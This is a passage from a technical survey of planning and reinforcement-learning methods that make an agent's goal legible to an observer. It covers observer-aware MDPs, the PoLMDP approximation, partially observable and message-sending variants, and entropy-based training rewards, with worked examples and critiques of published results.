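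The reward functions were legibility alone in the maze and the blocks task, legibility in both crosswalk tasks, and combinations of legibility with explicability and capability. Each run had a limit of 60 minutes and 2 GB of memory. Miura and Zilberstein varied the horizon and gave UCT between 0 and 100,000 rollouts, averaging over 10 runs. With 0 rollouts, UCT follows the task-optimal policy.

AO* failed to produce a policy within the limits for the legible maze and for the crosswalk task about awareness. The crosswalk has only 31 × 5 × 11 = 1,705 states, and an ordinary MDP of that size is trivial to solve. The beliefs make it hard because, with five actions and two possible moves by the pedestrian, each step can multiply the number of histories by ten. AO* did better with the blocks, where it could discard large parts of the search tree.

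UCT found policies that scored better than the task-optimal policy in every task except the maze with an explicability reward, where the task-optimal policy was already the best possible. Beating the task-optimal policy is a modest test, because that policy is not chosen for legibility and UCT starts from it. For the tasks that AO* couldn't solve, there was no optimal score to compare with, so UCT's policies could be close to the best or well short of it.

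Longer horizons generally made the tasks harder, except for the close-or-far crosswalk and the blocks task in which the agent shows its capability. In those two, the agent could change the observer's beliefs enough in the first few steps that the later steps hardly mattered. The two crosswalk tasks have the same states and actions, so how long the observer stays in doubt seems to affect difficulty at least as much as the size of the world does.

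The reported times don't include solving a separate MDP for each type. This must be done before the search because the observer model uses the optimal Q-value of every action in every state for every type. For the crosswalk, that is 1,705 × 5 × 2 = 17,050 values, which a computer can find quickly. With dozens of goals in a large world, this step could take longer than the search.

### Solvers since 2024

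In their 2024 paper on messages, Miura and Zilberstein modified UCT for an agent that can move and send a message in the same step. In a maze with nine moves and five message options (including silence), standard UCT has to try all 45 combinations at least once at every node. Many are pointless, since a false message is a bad idea whichever way the agent moves. The modified search splits the decision in two. One version chooses the message first and then the move, so it rarely explores moves combined with a message it has already found to be bad. The other version chooses the move first.

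One test is a recycling task in which a robot arm sorts food waste, diapers and water bottles into three bins. The observer knows that the robot sorts food correctly but does not know whether it classifies diapers as compost or whether it classifies bottles as trash, so there are four possible types of robot. The arm puts an item in the intended bin with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8, so a bottle in the trash may be a misclassification or a bad throw. A message naming the intended bin removes this ambiguity but carries a penalty.

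Miura and Zilberstein ran 30 random versions of this task and 60 random mazes, half of which rewarded the agent for hiding its goal. The agent searched again at every step, with 10,000 rollouts each time and a horizon of 50. Splitting the decision helped most clearly in the recycling task, made less difference in the mazes, and did worse than standard UCT in only a few cases. The worst-case difficulty is unchanged, because an OAMDP without messages is the special case in which silence is the only option.

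Miura and colleagues use a belief grid in two algorithms, both of which have theoretical guarantees that the existing method lacks. Grid-VI runs value iteration over the grid, while Grid-RTDP uses heuristic estimates to concentrate on promising states. Grid-RTDP improved about as quickly during a run as the existing method.

Whether a grid is practical depends mostly on the number of goals. With steps of 0.1, a grid has 11 points for two goals, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten, and the planner needs a copy of every state of the world for each point. A coarse grid can also lose weak evidence. If the planner rounded each belief to the nearest point, the move to J in the two-route example would change the observer's belief from 0.50 to 0.454, and rounding would return it to 0.5.

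Lepers and colleagues adapted heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), a POMDP method that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best possible value and explores where the gap between them is large. They designed their version for observers with a limited view, but they prove that any OAMDP whose observer uses the Boltzmann model and Bayes' rule can be rewritten in the form it needs. Because values can jump between neighbouring beliefs, the method doesn't generalise across beliefs and stores separate bounds for every pair of state and belief it visits.

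The starting bounds matter a lot. The simplest lower bound assumes the worst possible reward at every step, forever. With a worst penalty of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, this bound is −100. Lepers and colleagues instead take a policy known to finish the task and assume the worst belief penalty only until it does. If the policy takes ten steps, the bound is about −10 plus its return on the task. For the upper bound, they use the best return on the task alone, assuming that the observer is never in doubt.

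In their tests, HSVI stopped when the gap at the starting point fell below 0.001 or after an hour. The better bounds usually helped, especially for legibility and explicability, which converged much more slowly than predictability. Lepers and colleagues attribute the slower convergence partly to the mazes used for those two, which had more open space and so more paths to consider. Even when the hour runs out, the remaining gap limits how much better any other policy could be, whereas UCT gives the designer no such limit.

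## Replacing the evolving belief with a fixed reward

Even a small task can be hard to solve if the planner has to track the observer's changing belief. Faria and colleagues proposed the policy-legible MDP (PoLMDP) in 2022 to avoid this problem, and published a journal version in 2024. PoLMDP gives each action in each state a fixed score that measures how strongly the action points to the true goal. The agent maximises the discounted sum of these scores. Earlier moves don't affect the score, so the planner doesn't have to store a belief.

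Faria (2023), in *Using Legibility to Improve Interactions with Agents during Multi-User Interactions*, writes the PoLMDP as a tuple ⟨S, A, P, r_leg, γ, β⟩. The states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor come from the original task, and r_leg is the score. Planning takes three steps:

1. Solve an ordinary MDP for each candidate goal g and store its Q-values.
2. For every state and action, compute the score for the true goal g*:

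   r_leg(s, a) = exp(β Q(s, a; g*)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a; g))

   where the sum is over the candidate goals.
3. Solve one more MDP, with r_leg as its reward.

The legible MDP also needs Q-values for every goal, so the saving comes entirely from the final MDP, which has no more states than the original task. Its best policy depends only on the current state, so the agent can work out an action for every state in advance, including states it reaches by accident. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* points out that dynamic programming finds optimal Q-values in polynomial time, whereas planning in an OAMDP is PSPACE-complete. In Faria's test mazes, the PoLMDP planner always finished within two hours, but the legible-MDP planner often didn't.

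Faria connects the two methods through total variation distance, which is half the sum of |b(g) − b*(g)| over the candidate goals. When b* assigns probability 1 to the true goal g*, the distance is 1 − b(g*), so one minus the distance is the belief in the true goal. The PoLMDP reward therefore has the same form as a legible-MDP reward, but the legible MDP updates the belief after each move, while the PoLMDP recomputes it from the current state and action alone.

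### What the score measures

The formula for a Boltzmann observer divides exp(βQ) by a sum over actions, because the observer compares an action with the agent's other options in the same state, whereas the PoLMDP formula divides by a sum over goals. The PoLMDP result can't be a probability of choosing the action, although Faria calls it the probability of the state and action given the goal. In the two-route example with β = 1, the moves to J and L score 0.500 and 0.731, which add up to more than 1.

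These scores are the beliefs of a Boltzmann observer who forgets everything before each move and resets the prior for each goal to be proportional to Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; g)), summed over the available actions. This prior is higher for the goal with better prospects from the agent's current state. With equal priors, the observer's beliefs would instead be 0.454 and 0.693.

This works well in route-finding, although it sounds like a poor model of a person. For an agent on the direct route to A, the table compares the score with the beliefs of two Boltzmann observers, one who remembers earlier moves and one who returns to equal priors before each move.

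| Move | PoLMDP score | Observer who remembers | Observer who forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| To J | 0.500 | 0.454 | 0.454 |
| One step down the branch | 0.881 | 0.860 | 0.881 |
| Two steps down | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.881 |
| Arrival at A | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.881 |

The forgetful observer's belief never exceeds 0.881, because each step down the branch is equally good evidence. The PoLMDP score keeps rising because the agent's position reflects the moves that brought it there, and its values are the same as those from the path-cost formula for motion. Normalising over actions and restarting from equal priors would therefore make the score a worse match for an observer with a memory, even though it looks like the obvious correction.

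The PoLMDP score matches the motion formula only when the goals are equally far from the start, because the motion formula takes the starting distances into account and the score doesn't. Suppose the agent starts one step down the branch to B and goes back to J. Because it has turned away from B, both the motion formula and a Boltzmann observer give a belief in A of 0.881. The PoLMDP score is 0.500, because J is equally far from A and B. The score favours places far from rival goals, even if the agent's moves there are no more informative. In an example from *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, an agent fetching a golden apple keeps as far as it can from the other apples.

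Differences in reward between the goals cause a similar problem. Suppose arriving at B earns a bonus of 2. Every Q-value for B rises by 2, so an agent heading for B behaves as before, and a Boltzmann observer's beliefs don't change. But the PoLMDP scores fall from 0.500 to 0.119 for the move to J and from 0.731 to 0.269 for the move to L. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.9, adding 0.2 to every reward for B would also raise its Q-values by 2.

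The bonus has the same effect as making B about 7.4 (e²) times as likely before the agent moves. An observer might expect an agent to pursue the more valuable goal, but then the designer should choose that prior deliberately. With two goals, the bonus doesn't change which action scores highest in any one state, though it can change which route has the highest total. With three or more goals, it can also change the ranking of actions within a state, because it gives one rival goal more weight than the others.

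The designer can remove both problems by subtracting each goal's value at the starting state, V(s₀; g), from its Q-values before computing the score. Any constant then cancels, and the step back to J scores 0.881. The planner already has these values, but it has to solve the final MDP again for each new starting state.

### Forgetting what the observer has learned

The agent's position can replace its history only if the state records the evidence the observer has seen. Suppose the agent must pass through five doorways in a row, whether it is on errand A or errand B. At each doorway, the main door costs 1 on either errand, while the side door costs 2 on errand A and 3 on errand B. The Q-values at every doorway differ by the same amounts as at the start of the two-route example. Once the agent has passed through a doorway, its position doesn't show which door it used.

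If the true errand is A, the main door always scores 0.500 and the side door 0.731, so a PoLMDP agent uses all five side doors. Over the five doors, a Boltzmann observer's belief in A rises to 0.693, 0.836, 0.920, 0.963 and 0.983. The last side door adds only 0.020 to this belief but scores the same as the first.

An agent that tracked the belief and cared only about legibility would also use every side door. The methods differ once the designer penalizes detours. With a penalty of 0.2 per side door, on the scale of the belief reward, the agent that tracks the belief does best by using the first three side doors and then the main doors. The PoLMDP agent still uses five, since 0.731 − 0.2 is more than 0.500. If the observer had started with a belief of 0.99 in A, it would be best to use no side doors. A designer who knew this prior could build it into the score, but couldn't build in what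 the observer learns along the way.

An accident can also make the observer nearly certain of the wrong goal. The agent then has more reason to signal, but its scores stay the same. Faria's mazes don't test this well because a failed move, which has probability 0.15, leaves the robot where it was. Faria chose this over having the robot veer off course, partly because veering could affect legibility in unforeseen ways.

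One remedy is to stop signalling partway through. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* suggests that agents could switch between legible and optimal behaviour as needed, for example when the prey they are hunting begin to cluster. An agent could also switch when it estimates that the observer is convinced. It would have to apply Bayes' rule to its own moves, but this takes little computation because it involves only the history so far, not every possible future. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent in the example would switch after the third doorway.

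### Reaching the goal

Faria describes the PoLMDP as optimising both the task and the robot's expressiveness. However, the definition has no terminal states, and its only reward, r_leg, is positive for every action. Whether the agent finishes the task therefore depends on how the designer models arrival at the goal.

If the run ends at the goal and the agent earns nothing afterwards, the agent has a reason not to arrive. With γ = 0.9, it earns a total of 5 by waiting forever at a place where the score is 0.5, but it can earn at most 1 from the last move to the goal.

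If the agent instead stays at the goal and keeps earning the score, it has an incentive to go there. Suppose that moves always succeed and carry the same penalty whatever the goal. Each step on a shortest route to A brings the agent one step closer to A and at most one step closer to any other goal, so the score never falls along the route. No place scores higher than A, though some score almost as high. In the two-route example, the last cell of the passage behind L also scores 0.998, so the agent gains almost nothing by taking the final step. The cell scores this high because the shortest way from there to B runs through A.

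A more reliable choice is to end the run at the goal and subtract 1 from every score, so every step carries a penalty. Unlike penalties based on an evolving belief, these can't shrink towards zero, because a finite task has finitely many scores, all below 1. By the argument of Lepers and colleagues, an agent that doesn't discount will therefore finish, as long as it can always reach its goal.

In Faria's experiments with teams, every valid run finished within the limit of 200 steps, so the agents did reach their goals. The definition alone doesn't explain why, and neither does the step limit, which stops a run that has gone wrong but gives the agent no reason to finish.

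#### Keeping detours short

Faria also concludes that a PoLMDP agent chooses only actions that are optimal for the task. That is true in the thesis's example maze, where the legible route is one of the shortest, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. In the two-route example, with 1 subtracted from each score and no discounting, the penalties add up to 0.64 on the direct route and 0.33 on the longer route through L, so the agent takes the longer one.

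According to Faria, β determines how closely the agent follows the optimal expected reward. With the subtracted version, a very small β does have this effect, because all the scores are then close to 0.5, every step carries about the same penalty, and the agent prefers the route with fewer steps. In the two-route example, it takes the direct route if β is below about 0.26. But β also represents how rational the observer thinks the agent is, so lowering it to save a step means planning for an observer who draws weaker conclusions from everything the agent does.

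The per-step limit δ that Miura and Zilberstein proposed for the legible MDP suits this purpose better, and the designer can apply it before solving the final MDP. Setting δ to 0 makes Faria's conclusion true. If every move in the task has a negative reward, the remaining optimal actions also take the agent to its goal. A weighted sum of r_leg and the task reward works too. Either way, the problem remains an ordinary MDP.

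### When a fixed reward is good enough

The approximation suits tasks in which most of what the observer has learned can be inferred from the agent's position, such as a maze with equally valuable goals at similar distances from the start. The PoLMDP and the legible MDP produced similarly legible routes as the number of goals in Faria's mazes grew, with no significant difference on either method's measure. A fixed reward also suits an observer who sees only isolated moves. In Faria's tests with an IRL program, PoLMDP demonstrations had a clearer advantage over optimal ones when the examples were unconnected than when they formed a complete route.

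A fixed reward is riskier if the candidate goals have rewards on different scales, if the agent faces the same choice many times, or if chance outcomes can mislead the observer. To check for these problems without solving a legible MDP, a designer can simulate the finished policy and apply Bayes' rule to each run. If the agent keeps making detours long after the simulated observer is sure of the goal, or if the observer often settles on the wrong goal, the fixed reward leaves out too much of the history.

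## Planning for an observer who misses some of the behaviour

A planner that assumes the observer sees every step may send the agent on a detour down a corridor that the observer cannot see into. Lepers and colleagues drop this assumption in the partially observable OAMDP (PO-OAMDP). It extends the OAMDP with a set of observations, which can include "nothing seen", and a function O(o | a, x′), the probability that the observer receives observation o when the agent takes action a and arrives at x′.

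The observer may now be unsure of the agent's position as well as its goal, so the model keeps a probability for every combination of the two. If x is the position and g the goal, each new observation o changes these probabilities to

b′(x′, g) ∝ Σ O(o | a, x′) P(x′ | x, a) π(a | x, g) b(x, g)

The sum is over the earlier positions x and the actions a, and π is the Boltzmann policy the observer expects. Summing b′ over all positions gives the belief in each goal.

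The agent has to track the state of the world and the observer's whole table of probabilities. It can do this because the model assumes that the agent knows which observations the observer received. This assumption is reasonable if visibility depends only on where the agent is. If the observer misses things at random, the agent must be able to tell each time whether the observer noticed it. If it couldn't tell, it would need its own probabilities for what the observer believes.

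The agent can also use the model to communicate something other than its goal. In one of Lepers and colleagues' examples, an agent takes a longer route, hidden from the observer, and reappears at a place it could have reached only through two particular doors. The observer can infer that both doors are unlocked without seeing them.

### Learning from an absence

An observer who knows where to expect an agent can learn from not seeing it there. Suppose the observer in the two-route example can see only J. With β = 1 and equal priors, the belief in A develops as follows:

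| After move | Direct route through J | Route through L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

If the agent takes the direct route, the observer sees it at J and then loses sight of it, with almost no evidence about which branch it took. The observer never sees the agent on the other route, but can infer from its absence from J after the first move that it went to L. By the third move, an agent heading for B would probably have turned round and reached J, so its continued absence raises the observer's belief that it is heading for A to 0.89.

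Seeing nothing is weaker evidence if the observer often misses the agent. If the observer notices an agent at J only half the time, seeing nothing after the first move raises the belief in A to just 0.53.

Methods for robot motion tend to ignore what an observer could infer from not seeing the robot. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) scores only the part of a path in each observer's field of view, and adds up the scores if there are several observers. *Legibot* (2024) also ignores the unseen parts, and adds a penalty that encourages the robot to stay in view. *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* places a robot waiter's legible movements where a particular customer can see them. These methods avoid signalling where the observer can't see, but they can't plan for the observer to notice the robot's absence.

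The plan-recognition method in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* has the same gap. It can model a forgetful or distracted observer by dropping some of the observed actions, but then searches for any plan that contains the remaining actions, even one that includes steps the observer would surely have seen.

### What the agents did in the mazes

Lepers and colleagues tested the PO-OAMDP in grid mazes where the observer could see only some of the cells. The penalty was 0.01 for each move and 1 for hitting a wall. They set β to 100, so an extra step counted about as much in the observer's inference as it does in the two-route example at β = 1. In one maze, with three possible goals and a single visible row, the observer always saw the agent when it was in a visible cell. In another maze, the observer saw the agent in a visible cell with probability 0.5.

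The table gives the combined score, which includes the task reward and the penalties for doubt, with the discounted task cost in brackets. The first results column is for an agent that behaves exactly as the observer expects.

| True goal and chance of being seen | Boltzmann agent | Shortest path | Legible policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left goal, 1 | −6.76 (0.20) | −4.12 (0.13) | −3.59 (0.15) |
| Middle goal, 1 | −7.59 (0.20) | −3.56 (0.11) | −3.10 (0.18) |
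| Left goal, 0.5 | −4.32 (0.10) | −3.26 (0.08) | −3.02 (0.10) |

In the first maze, the legible agent bound for the left goal went to the leftmost visible cell. If it had gone straight up to the visible row, the place where it appeared would have slightly favoured the middle goal. It made its repeated appearances, described earlier, at that leftmost cell. Each appearance there was evidence for the left goal, and so was each disappearance, because an agent bound elsewhere might have continued along the row and stayed in view.

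One appearance wasn't enough because the observer expected a clumsy agent. The Boltzmann agent's task cost was 0.20, or about 22 moves, compared with 0.13, or about 14 moves, for the shortest path. An agent like that could easily end up at the left of the row by mistake.

Repeating the appearance is worthwhile only before a long hidden walk. Suppose the penalty for each step is the observer's remaining doubt, which is 0.2 now and will stay the same once the agent is out of sight. Stepping out and back takes two moves, with doubt of 0.2 after the first and 0.1 after the second. These moves add 0.3 in doubt penalties and 0.02 in task cost, but reduce the penalty by 0.1 on every step of the walk, so they are worthwhile if the walk is at least four steps long.

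In a smaller maze, where the goal was close to the visible row, the legible agent's plan used its absence from view to inform the observer. An agent heading for the middle goal would probably have appeared in the middle cell of the visible row on its second move. The legible agent, which was heading for the left goal, stayed out of that cell, and this lowered the observer's belief in the middle goal before the observer had seen the agent at all. The agent then entered the visible row further left, moved one more cell left along it and went to its goal.

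In the maze with unreliable sight, two paths led to the left goal. When the observer never missed anything, the agent took the shorter path. When the observer had a 0.5 chance of seeing the agent in each visible cell, the agent took the longer path, which had more visible cells. If the shorter path had one visible cell and the longer path had three, for example, the chance of being seen at least once would be 0.5 on the shorter path and 0.875 on the longer one. The longer path took roughly two extra moves, but the agent didn't have to wait to be noticed.

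#### Why the agent also needed a task reward

Once the agent had crossed the visible row on the left, the penalties for doubt were so small that the solver had trouble finding a policy that finished. Lepers and colleagues therefore combined the legibility reward with the task reward in this case. An explicability reward didn't need the task reward, because an agent that lingers starts to look random.

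Without the task reward, an agent rewarded for predictable actions could stand in a corner hidden from the observer and push downwards against a wall forever. The observer guessed every action correctly because it believed the agent was probably somewhere else, where moving down made sense.

#### Bounding the value

The two starting bounds that HSVI uses, described earlier, give this range for the best possible value of each state and belief:

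V_π(s) + R_min N_π(s) ≤ V*(s, b) ≤ V_task(s)

V_π(s) is the task return of some policy π that finishes, N_π(s) is the discounted number of steps π takes, and R_min is the worst possible belief reward for one step. V_task(s) is the best possible task return.

For the left goal in the first maze, the lower bound at the start is about −18.5 and the upper bound is −0.13, with the shortest path as π and a worst Euclidean distance of √2. HSVI narrows this range by simulating runs. At each step it takes the action with the best upper bound, then follows the outcome that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty. It updates both bounds from the values of the next states and beliefs, first during the run and then again in reverse order.

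The problems were small. The mazes drawn in Lepers and colleagues' shorter account have seven columns and seven or eight rows. With three goals, a seven-by-seven maze has at most 147 combinations of position and goal, though infinitely many beliefs about them are possible. The maze in which the agent went back and forth was larger.

### Plans whose observations fit few goals

An observer can also rule out goals without using probabilities. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) defines a controlled observability problem as a tuple ⟨D, G, Ω, O⟩. D is a deterministic planning problem without its goal, G is the set of candidate goals and Ω is the set of observations. O gives one observation for each pair of an action and its resulting state, but different pairs can produce the same observation.

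The observer's belief is the set of states the world could be in. For each observation, the observer updates this set to all the states that an action could have reached from the previous set while producing that observation. A plan is j-legible if it achieves the true goal and at most j candidate goals are possible in the final set. The observer receives the whole sequence of observations after the plan has finished.

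Suppose the observer in the two-route example is in another room. They hear a click when the agent enters L and a chime when it reaches either goal, and they can count the silent steps. On the direct route, the chime comes on the fourth move, which fits both A and B. On the route through L, a click on the first move and a chime on the fifth fit only A, because an agent that went back for B would need six moves. Of the two plans, therefore, only the longer one is 1-legible.

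This definition needs no β or prior, and it gives a guarantee if the observer knows the planning problem. But it ignores how plausible each explanation is. After the click, a Boltzmann observer would give A a probability of 0.69, whereas an observer who only rules out impossible goals would consider both goals possible until the chime. The definition also doesn't reward early clarity. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that a robot building a chair should start with the seat or back instead of the legs if an observer might think it is building a table. Under their definition, the order makes no difference because only the final set of possibilities counts.

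The method lets a robot influence what the observer notices as well as choose its own actions. In the demonstration, a robot adds sugar to a cup while a person wonders whether it is adding salt. Two containers hold sugar, but only one has a label. The legible plan is to ask the person to pass the labelled container. This gets the person's attention, so they see the robot pick up and pour sugar. To hide the ingredient, the robot instead asks the person to stir something and uses the unlabelled container while they are distracted.

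The search method can add unnecessary actions. If j is more than 1, its heuristic favours plans that keep j − 1 of the rival goals possible, even though the definition only sets a maximum. In a blocks example with j = 2, the true goal was to put A on B, and the rivals were B on C and D on C. The legible plan had eight actions, two of which put B on C, while the shortest plan had six. An observer who knew the starting arrangement and could see which block the robot held could have ruled out both rivals after the shorter plan.

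With five candidate goals and j = 3, finding a plan took an average of 204 seconds for blocks problems, 14 for storage problems and 383 for problems in which a robot carries objects between rooms. The method found no plan for 3 of the 15 blocks problems and 1 of the 10 carrying problems. Kulkarni and colleagues call these four problems unsolvable, but they ran only the first pass of a search that needs further passes to guarantee finding a plan if one exists.

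### Adding messages to actions

A robot that someone can't see may still be able to speak to them. In the model from Miura and Zilberstein's 2024 paper, the communicative OAMDP, the observer learns from both the action a and the message m, which may be silence:

b′(g) ∝ b(g) × π(a | s, g) × P(m | g) × P(s′ | s, a, g)

With the message probabilities from Miura and Zilberstein's experiments, the message "A" multiplies the odds on A by four in the two-route example. Silence usually has a probability of 0.5 whatever the goal, so the observer learns nothing from it, though an absence in the PO-OAMDP is informative. But if no true message is available for a goal, the observer expects an agent with that goal to stay silent, so silence is evidence for that goal.

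Whether the agent should send a message or take a detour depends on the message's cost and on λ. In the two-route example, sending "A" with the first move on the direct route reduces the sum of Euclidean distances from 1.01 to 0.39. The silent route through L has a sum of 0.55 but takes one more move. If λ = 0.5, the detour isn't worthwhile, but the message is if it costs less than 0.61 moves. If λ = 0.8, the message is the best choice up to a cost of 1.64 moves, and above that the silent detour is best. A message can be worth sending even if it costs more than the extra move, because it leaves the observer with less doubt.

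The model probably overestimates the effect of repetition. It treats every message as new evidence, so saying "A" twice multiplies the odds by 16, but a person who doubted the first message might learn little from hearing it again.

Miura and Zilberstein's experiments compare only ways of searching for a policy. They don't measure how much an agent gains by communicating, because every agent could send messages, at costs drawn at random from 0 to 0.25 in the mazes and 0 to 0.5 in the recycling task. The experiments had no human observers, and Miura and Zilberstein leave user studies to future work.

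### Showing, telling or waiting to be seen

Showing works best when the observer has a clear view and the informative action takes little extra effort. Telling suits an observer who can hear the agent but not see it, provided they understand and trust the message. The agent can also wait. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) describes a robot working with someone who sometimes leaves the room. The planner tracks what the person could have seen and what they might assume the robot did while they were away. It can have the robot tell them something, answer a question, or postpone a physical action until they are there to see it.

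The agent may have to wait a long time to be seen if the observer rarely looks. If the observer watches each step with an independent probability p, and the agent can tell when it is being watched, the average wait is (1 − p)/p steps, which is one step at p = 0.5 and four at p = 0.2. In the two-route example, going through L adds another step, so showing the goal would take an average of two or five extra steps, and even a message with a fairly large penalty might be better. But if the agent has other useful work to do in the meantime, waiting may have no downside.

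A planner can also take the observer's own decisions into account. *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (Che, Okamura and Sadigh, 2018) combines a robot's motion with visual, audio or touch signals, using a model of how both affect where a person walks. A planner like this can consider a signal's effect on the person's path as well as its effect on their beliefs. *Planning Ahead with RSA* (Das, Duff and colleagues, 2026) plans messages in a changing environment using the rational speech acts framework, in which speakers and listeners reason about each other's choices.

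A designer could also put all three options in one PO-OAMDP, because the probability of each observation can depend on the agent's action. Speaking would be an action the observer can hear even when the agent is out of sight, and waiting would be an ordinary action. The model would also have to give the observer a reason to believe messages. With two symmetric goals and β = 1, a penalty of 1.39 for a false message would make a true message four times as likely as a false one, as in Miura and Zilberstein's experiments. The planner could then compare the options directly, but would have more actions to search at every step.

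## Training a reinforcement learner to be legible

A planner for a legible MDP needs the probabilities of each action's outcomes, but a reinforcement learner can do without them because it tries actions and adjusts its policy according to the rewards that follow. Several of these methods use Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate of every Q-value. After each move, it shifts the estimate for the state and action it just used towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state.

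The designer can account for an observer after training by adjusting the finished policy, or during training by changing the reward, either with a formula or with feedback from someone who is watching. The designer can also train policies for all the goals together and reward them for differing from one another.

### Adjusting a policy after training

Persiani and Hellström leave the training alone. Their agent learns Q-values for each candidate policy in the usual way. When it acts, it adds a penalty to the Q-values for its true goal g*:

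Q_leg(s, a) = Q(s, a; g*) + λ log b(g* | s, a)

Here b(g* | s, a) is the belief that an observer with equal priors would form after seeing only this action in this state. The logarithm is zero if the action leaves no doubt, and becomes more negative the more the action suggests a different policy. In the two-route example with β = 1, the logarithm is −0.79 for the move to J and −0.37 for the move to L. The move to L adds one step, so the agent chooses it if λ is above 2.36.

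The first test was a seven-by-seven grid with goals in three corners and λ = 1. Under the ordinary policies, the agent walked to a wall next to its goal and followed it. Under the legible policies, the agent picked whichever wall made its goal clear, and for one goal it walked through the middle of the grid to stay away from the other two goals.

The designer can change λ, the candidate policies or the observer's Q-values without retraining the agent. The drawback is that the penalty covers only the next action, because Q(s, a; g*) assumes that the agent will act optimally for the task afterwards. The agent therefore can't account for an ambiguous step that leads to a state where the following step is very clear.

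The formula compares policies, so it also works for tasks with no end state. A legible MDP could handle such tasks too, since its candidates can be any reward functions, but the designer would have to solve that MDP. Persiani and Hellström tested the formula on such a task in the tunnels with coloured cells. They trained one deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, on 30,000 random tunnels, each with obstacles and patches of a single colour. They then showed the network a four-colour tunnel one colour at a time to get Q-values for four policies.

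The table gives averages over 200 episodes. The rewards are shares of the maximum available, and legibility is the average belief in the true policy.

| λ | Reward from own colour | Reward from other colours | Episodes without a collision | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
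| 2 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

The ordinary policy has a legibility of 0.30, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. At λ = 1, legibility rises to 0.48 with little loss of reward. The observer's beliefs here are based on single moves, so an observer who remembered earlier moves would probably be much more certain. *The Mirror Agent Model* reports the same gains.

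Persiani and Hellström conclude that the agent's performance drops noticeably only when λ is high. That is a fair summary of the reward results, but collisions rose from 1% of episodes to 5% even at the smallest λ they tried. A likely reason is that all four policies avoid obstacles, so the agent gets no legibility reward for avoiding one, since doing so doesn't help an observer identify its colour. Where collisions matter, the designer could first apply Miura and Zilberstein's per-step limit δ, which removes actions that lose a lot of reward, whatever the value of λ.

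Persiani and Hellström describe the observer in their test as greedy, meaning that it expects each policy to take its best action every time. Taken literally, this would leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, because any other action would reduce the belief in g* to zero and incur an infinite penalty. The observer must have given other actions some probability, and the effect of each value of λ depends on how much.

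### Rewarding a drop in uncertainty

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Improvement and Evaluation of the Policy Legibility in Reinforcement Learning*, put the observer into the training reward:

R_L = R + λ [H(before) − H(after)], where H = −Σ b(g) log b(g)

R is the task reward and H is the entropy of the observer's belief. If the action has random outcomes, H(after) is an average over them. The observer uses Bayes' rule and expects the agent to follow an ordinary Q-learning policy, so the method trains that policy first and then trains the legible one.

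Liu and colleagues' example is a maze with six exits, where the agent's goal is exit F. The ordinary agent seemed to be heading for exit B from step 7 to step 9, and the simulated observer didn't identify F as the goal until step 11. With the agent trained with the extra reward, the observer identified F at step 8. This is a single example, and the observer is based on the same assumptions as the planner. Liu and colleagues add that people's evaluations agreed, but give no figures.

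Entropy measures how sure the observer is, whether or not the observer is right. The table compares the fall in entropy with the rise in the log of the observer's belief in A, for an agent heading for A in the two-route example with β = 1.

| Move | Belief in A | Fall in entropy | Rise in log belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| From S to J | 0.500 to 0.454 | 0.004 | −0.10 |
| From S to L | 0.500 to 0.693 | 0.076 | 0.33 |
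| From J, one step towards A | 0.454 to 0.860 | 0.284 | 0.64 |
| From J, one step towards B | 0.454 to 0.101 | 0.362 | −1.50 |

So the entropy reward does reward confident wrong guesses. It is even larger for the step towards B than for the step towards A, because the move to J has already shifted the observer's belief towards B. An agent that has to reach A will later correct the mistake, and loses that reward as the observer's uncertainty returns. The task reward therefore keeps the agent from misleading the observer. In a task with no end state, the agent might never have to correct the mistake.

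Rewarding confidence in any goal makes more sense in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025), where the agent is the observer and chooses actions to find out what someone else is trying to do. It doesn't know the true goal, so it can't use its belief in that goal as a reward. Instead it maximises Σ b(g)², the probability it expects to have assigned to the right goal if its beliefs are accurate. A legible agent can use log b(g*) because it knows its own goal.

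The dependence on history that ruled out ordinary value iteration remains after changing the measure. A Q-learner that stores one value for each state and action therefore averages over the histories that occurred in training. Giving it the observer's belief as an input would solve this but make the learning problem larger.

### What a reward for improvement adds up to

The discount factor determines whether an agent rewarded for each improvement in the observer's belief will try to improve that belief early.

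Let D₀ be the belief's distance from the truth at the start and Dₜ the distance after t moves. The agent earns λ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) for each move. Every distance after D₀ then appears twice in the discounted total. It appears as the end of one move, with weight −γᵗ⁻¹, and as the start of the next, with weight γᵗ. These add up to −(1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹. If the run never ends and the distances stay bounded, the total is

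Σ γᵗ λ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = λD₀ − λ(1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Dₜ₊₁

The first term is the same whatever the agent does. The second is the legible MDP's objective multiplied by λ(1 − γ). Rewarding improvement therefore favours early clarity, but only weakly if γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, a weight of 1 on the improvement has the same effect as a weight of 0.01 on the distance.

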